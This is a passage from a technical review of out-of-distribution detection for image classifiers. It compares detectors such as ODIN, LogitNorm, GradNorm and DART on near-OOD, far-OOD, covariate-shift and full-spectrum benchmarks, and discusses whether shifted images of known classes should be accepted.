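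Poor tuning is less likely to explain ODIN's near-OOD results on CIFAR than on DomainNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that they kept out of the test. These images closely resemble one of the near-OOD test sets, yet ODIN still did worse than the softmax score. For ImageNet, they tuned it on images from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD collection, so the tuning may have favored far-OOD performance.

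The results also cast doubt on the temperature explanation. If ignoring the second class caused ODIN's losses, the maximum logit should also do badly on near-OOD images, because it ignores that class too. But it was only about half a point below the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class ImageNet, and slightly above it on CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. Ignoring the second class therefore probably explains only a small part of ODIN's losses on this benchmark, and the perturbation is a likely cause of the rest.

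### Other methods with the same pattern, and one with the reverse

Many other detectors show a similar imbalance. On the full ImageNet, 14 of the other 18 post-hoc methods beat the softmax score on far-OOD images, but only 6 did on near-OOD images. The nearest-neighbor method, for example, gained 5.0 points on far-OOD images and lost 4.9 on near-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD images has been slower partly because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD datasets. This focus could produce the imbalance even if no score is inherently better at detecting unfamiliar styles than unfamiliar classes.

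A trade-off is not inevitable either. ASH, a post-hoc method that removes small feature values, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 78.2% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7%. Combining ASH with AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised them further to 82.2% and 96.1%.

Training with Outlier Exposure produced the reverse pattern on the 200-class ImageNet, raising near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowering far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. Its outliers were photographs of the other 800 ImageNet classes, so training exposed the network to new classes in a familiar style. The imbalance may therefore depend on which differences the training emphasizes.

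### Why near and far are not the same as class and style

The DomainNet and OpenOOD results agree only loosely, because near-OOD and far-OOD don't correspond exactly to shifts in class and style. DomainNet's photographs of new classes are comparable to a near-OOD set, and its sketches of new classes to a far-OOD set. But its sketches of known classes, which isolate the effect of style, have no equivalent in OpenOOD, because both OpenOOD groups contain only new classes.

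A higher far-OOD score can therefore reflect a greater change in appearance or less similar classes. On CIFAR, the far-OOD images differ in both ways.

On ImageNet, the far-OOD label is an even weaker guide to style, because it depends only on measured difficulty. Two of the three far-OOD sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, consist largely of ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues report that LogitNorm still improved the softmax score's AUROC from 88.4% to 94.6% on iNaturalist and from 84.9% to 90.8% on OpenImage-O. LogitNorm can evidently help detect some new classes that don't differ obviously in style, so the DomainNet result doesn't extend to every new class.

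The near-OOD average also hides a difference between datasets. ImageNet's near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. Ding and colleagues give separate results for the two:

| OOD set | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, LogitNorm | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
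| SSB-hard | 72.1% | 67.5% | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| NINCO | 80.0% | 81.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% |

LogitNorm's entire near-OOD loss comes from SSB-hard. SSB-hard is probably the closest match to DomainNet's photographs of new classes because it shares a source with the training images, and the loss there fits the DomainNet pattern. The loss could also occur because SSB-hard's classes are more similar to the training classes. Distinguishing these explanations would require new classes that are equally similar to the training classes but come from several sources.

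### Changing only the style on ImageNet

The near-OOD and far-OOD groups lack a comparison between unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar styles, which *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides. It tests post-hoc detectors on altered images of known ImageNet classes, with the detectors' settings tuned on images of new classes. The next table compares the resulting AUROC figures with the near-OOD results for the same network, a ResNet-50. The comparison does not address whether a detector should flag such altered images at all.

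| Images | Softmax score | ODIN | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (near-OOD) | 76.0% | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| Known classes in new styles (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Known classes, corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 78.5% | 76.8% | 82.5% |
| Known classes, newly collected images (ImageNet-V2) | 58.5% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Images generated by Stable Diffusion | 69.9% | 78.6% | 73.1% |

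The DomainNet pattern recurs for ODIN, which scored 5.0 points higher than the softmax score on new styles and 1.3 points lower on near-OOD classes. It also did worse on corrupted images, so its advantage doesn't extend to every kind of covariate shift. Across all eight sets in Mondal and colleagues' test, which also include adversarial attacks, ODIN averaged 67.6% and the softmax score 68.0%.

The energy score did even better than ODIN on new styles while almost matching the softmax score on near-OOD classes. The improvement on styles therefore doesn't require perturbation. Mondal and colleagues tested only post-hoc methods, so their results don't show whether Generalized ODIN and LogitNorm behave the same way.

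### New classes hidden inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) keeps the image source constant in a different way. Its 655 OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, but people and AI models checked that none belongs to the 1,000 classes. With EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO, and 1.3 times as high as on the hardest of the other benchmarks.

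This supports the view that new classes are especially hard to detect when nothing else about the images has changed. But the images are an unusual sample, because each was in the validation set under the name of a known class and many probably resemble that class closely. The high error rate may be due to this resemblance as much as to the shared source.

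## Shifted images of known classes that should be accepted

In the DomainNet and ImageNet-R tests, a detector scores higher when it flags a known class in a new style. Many researchers would count this as an error, because a sketch of a horse still shows a horse and the classifier may label it correctly. How these images are counted affects how good each method looks, since ODIN and Generalized ODIN had their clearest advantage on unfamiliar styles.

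### The case for accepting and the case for flagging

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat images with covariate shift as ID because the classifier should be able to classify them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which a classifier should still recognize. On this view, the detector should reject only new classes, so rejecting a sketch of a known class is a false alarm.

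Li and colleagues argue that researchers must choose between generalizing to shifted data and detecting it, and that many applications need generalization. A medical classifier, for example, should work on images from another hospital, and a digit reader should work on typed digits. Designers also build networks to ignore such changes, for instance through data augmentation, which trains a network to give the same prediction for altered copies of an image. The better this works, the less a shift affects the network's predictions, and the harder it is to detect the shift from them.

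Mondal and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate shift because it can make a classifier's output unreliable. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) give the example of an unusually bright X-ray, which staff could correct by adjusting the machine. They accept that generalizing to shifted images may be better than flagging them for something like an online image classifier, where nobody controls the input and mistakes are less serious.

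A middle position is to count only the shifted images that the classifier labels correctly as ID. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts this approach, failure detection, with new-class detection, which counts every shifted image of a known class as ID. Under failure detection, a detector is not penalized for rejecting a sketch that the classifier would have mislabeled. This seems closest to what a user needs, but whether the detector should accept an image then depends on the classifier. If a better classifier recognizes the same sketch, the detector should accept it.

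### Why detectors may answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues' main claim is that existing detectors do not measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure how strongly the classifier's output favors one known class over the others, while feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

One test of confidence scores used ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given more than one correct label. These are ordinary ID images, but a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. The scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, an unfamiliar class. The network was as confident on these as on ID images, and all the confidence scores were close to chance at separating the two.

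Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labels that a real detector would not have. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, that error was over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images.

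They also restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that best separated a given OOD set from ImageNet. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average across four networks. However, the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what unfamiliar images to expect.

These experiments concern new classes, so they don't establish that a detector should accept shifted images of known ones. A test of Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of outlier images, is more relevant. Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new-class sets but reduced its accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. Training a network to detect new classes can therefore make it generalize worse. This result doesn't apply to post-hoc detectors such as ODIN, which leave the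 classifier's predictions unchanged.

### Shifts that do harm predictions

Some covariate shifts are worth flagging, and detectors can miss them. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks or color charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks or color charts. The lesions still belonged to the known classes, but purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

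Most detectors detected the ink more easily when its color was similar to a lesion's. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The paper is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

Charts with different ink colors might also have differed in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues recolored the charts in the photographs. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the other charts the average color of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-colored charts.

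A test on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the effect depends on which features the network has learned to use. The network was trained to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright in X-rays. Anthony and colleagues added small squares to the images, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the bright squares than for the dark ones.

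On the skin photographs, the average drop from lesion-like to other colors was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones, a group that includes ODIN. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is because color already varies widely among the training images. The Mahalanobis detector divides the squared shift along each feature direction by the variance in that direction:

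contribution to the score = shift² / variance

A shift of 6 in a direction with a variance of 36 contributes 1, while a shift of 3 in a direction with a variance of 1 contributes 9. A large change in color can therefore count for less than a small change in something that varies little. In line with this, directions that responded more to ink color tended to have higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

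Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using the color charts, and the correction also worked when they tested it on ink. The method still required examples of unwanted objects in advance. Varying the colors during training was less reliable, and the strongest version lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

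The data give only weak support to one defense of accepting shifted images, that detectors miss black ink because it does little harm. Across ink colors, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, and black ink's nine-point loss matters in a cancer test. But a loss of that size also suggests that the classifier still labels many of these images correctly, so flagging all of them would reject many good predictions.

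Park and colleagues had already found that no single score was a dependable alarm for such shifts. They tested the softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on three classifiers:

| Task | Training data | Shifted data | Scores that detected the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | People aged 26 | Younger people, down to age 1 | Softmax score and ODIN |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Reviews from 2005 | Reviews from later years, up to 2014 | Mahalanobis |
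| Gender from hand X-rays | Normal brightness | Darker and brighter images | All three |

The features of the younger faces moved into the space between the two classes, which lowered the classifier's confidence, but they stayed close to the training data. The features of the later reviews moved away from both the training data and the decision boundary, so the classifier became more confident about them. On the reviews, the softmax score and ODIN had AUROCs below 50%.

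### Full-spectrum testing

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adds shifted images of known classes to the ID side of the test, so a detector must accept them while still rejecting new classes.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two detectors each score six images, where a higher score means more familiar:

| Images | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of known classes | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70 |
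| Sketches of known classes | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.65 |
| Photographs of new classes | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.40 |

Detector A reacts strongly to sketches, and B hardly reacts at all. Suppose the classifier labels both familiar photographs and the first sketch correctly, but gets the second sketch wrong. The two detectors then have these AUROCs:

| Definition of the task | Detector A | Detector B |
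|---|---|---|
| New classes are OOD, sketches left out | 75% | 75% |
| New classes and all sketches are OOD | 87.5% | 75% |
| New classes are OOD, sketches are ID (full-spectrum) | 37.5% | 75% |
| New classes and mislabeled images are OOD (failure detection) | 66.7% | 88.9% |

The detectors are equally good at telling photographs of known classes from photographs of new ones. Flagging sketches raises A's result by 12.5 points if the sketches count as OOD, and lowers it by 37.5 points if they count as ID.

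Likewise, in the 2022 paper's tests on handwritten digits, earlier detectors were almost perfect on the usual benchmark but did much worse once the in-distribution data included shifted digits. A score based only on low-level feature statistics, which measures covariate shift, was also almost perfect on the usual benchmark, so a detector could do well there without recognizing new classes at all.

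The problem extends beyond digits. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that the detectors it tested gave lower scores to corrupted and restyled images of known classes than to images of new classes. On that evidence, a threshold strict enough to reject most images of new classes would also reject most of these shifted images.

### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

The full-spectrum test on the 200-class version of ImageNet adds ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the in-distribution test data, as *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes.

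Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report full-spectrum results for more than twenty post-hoc detectors. None of these scores an image purely by cosine or by feature norm, but three come close:

- The nearest-neighbor detector rescales features to length 1 before comparing them. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so only the angle matters.
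- GradNorm's score grows with the size of the feature vector.
- SHE takes the dot product of the feature vector and a typical vector for the predicted class. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the score.

The next table compares the full-spectrum results with Mondal and colleagues' results for the same five OOD sets without shifted ID images. All figures are AUROCs for a ResNet-50. The last column, also from Mondal and colleagues, shows how well each score separates ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

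| Score | Unshifted ID images | Full-spectrum | ImageNet-R counted as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 81.5% | 67.7% | 80.5% |
| ODIN | 83.6% | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Energy score | 84.0% | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| Nearest neighbor | 82.5% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| SHE | 84.1% | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| GradNorm | 83.3% | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| ASH | 88.7% | 76.3% | 85.2% |

All seven scores did worse on the full-spectrum test. ODIN lost about 15 points, and its lead over the softmax score shrank from 2 points to 0.6. The nearest-neighbor detector lost about 16 points and ended up below the softmax score. GradNorm and SHE, the two scores that depend on length, lost the least, about 8 and 10 points respectively.

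The last column suggests why. GradNorm and SHE respond the least to new styles, so their performance drops less when restyled images are added to the ID side. The energy score and the nearest-neighbor detector respond the most, and their performance drops the most. ASH also responds strongly to new styles, but it has the best full-spectrum result because it started more than four points ahead on new classes.

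GradNorm beat the nearest-neighbor detector by the most on iNaturalist, with 87.6% against 67.8%, and by almost as much on SSB-hard, with 61.3% against 43.8%. The nearest-neighbor detector did worse than guessing on SSB-hard once the ID side included shifted images.

The evidence does not yet show that length resists covariate shift better than direction does, because GradNorm also uses the class probabilities and SHE also uses direction. The advantage was much smaller on the 200-class version of ImageNet, where GradNorm's full-spectrum AUROC was 63.2%, compared with 62.8% for the nearest-neighbor detector and 61.4% for the softmax score. On unshifted images, GradNorm was well behind the softmax score, at 79.7% against 87.4%.

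Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), gives every feature vector the same length. It sorts the entries of a vector by size and replaces them with the average sorted values of ID images. If the average profile is 4, 2 and 1, the vector (5, 1, 3) becomes (4, 1, 2). Images then differ only in which features are large. With the energy score, RAS had an AUROC of 86.6% on unshifted ImageNet and 70.3% on the full-spectrum test. It improved on the plain energy score in both tests, but the shifted images lowered its AUROC by about 16 points, almost as much as they lowered the plain energy score's. This suggests that fixing the length of the feature vector does little against covariate shift.

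### Counting covariate shift as OOD

Mondal and colleagues take the opposite approach. In the 2026 extension of their 2025 conference paper, they count only ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID and test whether detectors flag eight kinds of altered or unusual images. Three are the shifted sets from the full-spectrum test. The other five come from the BROAD collection and consist of images produced by two adversarial attacks, images generated by Stable Diffusion and by BigGAN, and images with several labels.

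These are AUROC figures for eight of the 21 detectors. TempScale is the softmax score with a calibration temperature. PLF, Mondal and colleagues' method, applies a three-segment piecewise linear function to each feature before computing the energy score. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | Average of eight sets | New styles | Corruptions | BigGAN images |
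|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempScale | 71.7% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 61.6% |
| PLF | 71.2% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 54.0% |
| ASH | 70.4% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 54.1% |
| ViM | 69.8% | 87.9% | 84.9% | 38.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 68.1% | 87.6% | 85.0% | 37.9% |
| Softmax score | 68.0% | 80.5% | 78.5% | 41.4% |
| ODIN | 67.6% | 85.5% | 76.8% | 44.3% |
| GradNorm | 65.2% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 75.6% |

TempScale came first and ODIN 13th. GradNorm came 17th and SHE 16th, though both had done well on the full-spectrum test. ASH was near the top in both, so a detector that does well under one definition doesn't always do badly under the other.

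The ranking depends heavily on the BigGAN images. Fifteen of the 21 detectors had AUROCs below 50% on them, so these images usually scored as more familiar than real photographs. Without this set, ViM would have the highest average, at 74.3%, and TempScale would drop to fifth, at 73.2%.

TempScale's 20-point gain on BigGAN from a single fixed temperature is also puzzling. The softmax score and the maximum logit both had AUROCs of about 42% on these images, and a moderate temperature should give a ranking somewhere between the two. On new classes, TempScale beat the plain softmax score by less than two points. The BigGAN result needs an independent check before anyone relies on the ranking.

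The disagreement over definitions extends to images with several labels. In this benchmark, a detector should flag them, and the softmax score did so best, with an AUROC of 70.1%. Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with several correct labels to argue the opposite, that a detector that flags them is rejecting ordinary ID images.

### DART: following a shift that affects every image

Both kinds of test compare shifted images with unshifted ones, but in practice a change such as fog or a dirty lens affects known and unknown objects alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, a detector designed to accept known classes and reject new ones as conditions change for both.

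DART is based on the observation that ID and OOD features remain fairly well separated under such a shift, but the direction separating them moves. DART estimates this direction from the images it receives. It keeps two running averages of feature vectors, called prototypes, one for images that seem to be ID and one for images that seem to be OOD, and uses the line between them as the separating direction. It needs neither labels nor training images, and it doesn't change the classifier's weights.

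The method works through the images in batches:

1. It computes the softmax score of every image in the first batch and splits the batch at a threshold. Otsu's method, a standard technique for dividing data into two groups, chooses the threshold that best separates the groups' average scores.
2. It averages the feature vectors in each group to get the first two prototypes.
3. In the next batch, it measures each image's distance to the ID prototype, d_ID, and to the OOD prototype, d_OOD. The score is d_OOD / (d_ID + d_OOD), which is close to 1 for images near the ID prototype.
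4. It splits the batch again, discards images unusually far from their prototype, and averages the rest of each group.
5. It moves each prototype part of the way toward the new average and continues with the next batch.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because different shifts affect different layers. In one test, blur made ID and OOD images harder to separate in the early layers, while random noise did so in the later ones.

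Suppose the network has a single feature, with prototypes at 10 for known classes and 6 for unknown ones. Fog then lowers the feature by the same amount for every image:

| Conditions | Feature and score, known class | Feature and score, unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog, down by 1 | 9, score 0.75 | 5, score 0.17 |
| Sudden thick fog, down by 5 | 5, score 0.17 | 1, score 0.36 |

In light fog, DART sorts the images correctly and its prototypes can follow the change. In sudden thick fog, known images fall closer to the old OOD prototype, and DART swaps the two groups. Later updates would preserve the mistake.

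DART therefore checks for such a reversal at regular intervals. It averages the features of the images that the softmax score currently marks as familiar. If the ID prototype is more than twice as far from this average as the OOD prototype, and also points in a less similar direction, DART swaps the two. In a test with simulated camera noise, DART recovered with this check and failed badly without it. The check relies on the softmax score still being right more often than wrong.

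### DART's gains and the batches behind them

Lee, Yang and colleagues applied 15 corruptions at their highest severity to both ID and OOD images. The table shows average AUROC over five OOD sets for each training set. The detector OODD also adapts during testing, but it updates only its record of OOD features.

| Training set and images | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | OODD | DART |
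|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 86.9% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 72.8% | 80.0% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 73.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.3% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 61.6% | 64.5% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 83.6% | 77.7% |

On corrupted ImageNet images, DART was 9 points ahead of ODIN, the best of the other detectors, and reduced FPR95 from 59.3% to 19.2%. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors did much worse than guessing. Both compare images with the original training features, and corruption evidently moved images of known classes further from those features than images of unknown classes. On CIFAR-100, OODD had a higher AUROC than DART, although DART's FPR95 was slightly lower.

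DART also worked with CLIP, where it used MCM instead of the softmax score to sort the first batch. MCM's AUROC fell from 96.4% on clean images to 81.4% on corrupted ones, while DART's fell from 99.7% to 96.3%.

The comparison with fixed scores isn't entirely even. In the main tests, half of every batch consisted of OOD images from a single dataset. DART could therefore learn during the test what that dataset looked like, whereas ODIN scored each image separately. Some of DART's advantage may come from telling two datasets apart by their general appearance. Its results on individual datasets are consistent with this. With corrupted images, it reached 99.4% on textures but only 66.6% on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers.

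On clean ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, DART's AUROC stayed between 91% and 95% when the OOD images came from two datasets, but fell to 68.1% when they came from all five. Lee, Yang and colleagues consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since a car's camera may capture an unknown vehicle but not a medical scan. Mixing corruptions hurt DART less but removed most of its lead. When each batch contained all 15 corruptions, DART's AUROC was 92.7%, compared with 92.2% for ODIN.

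Lee, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that batches with very unequal numbers of known and OOD images can make the prototypes unstable. They report that DART still works when only 1% of the images are OOD, provided that a suitable starting procedure fixes the separating direction early. The threshold always divides a batch into two groups, even when the batch contains no OOD images. In that case, the less typical known images would form the "OOD" group and pull its prototype toward the known classes.

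DART's results also do not show whether the accepted predictions are correct. In its test, accepting a heavily corrupted photograph of a dog counts as a success even if the classifier labels it a cat. Under failure detection, accepting that photograph would be an error.
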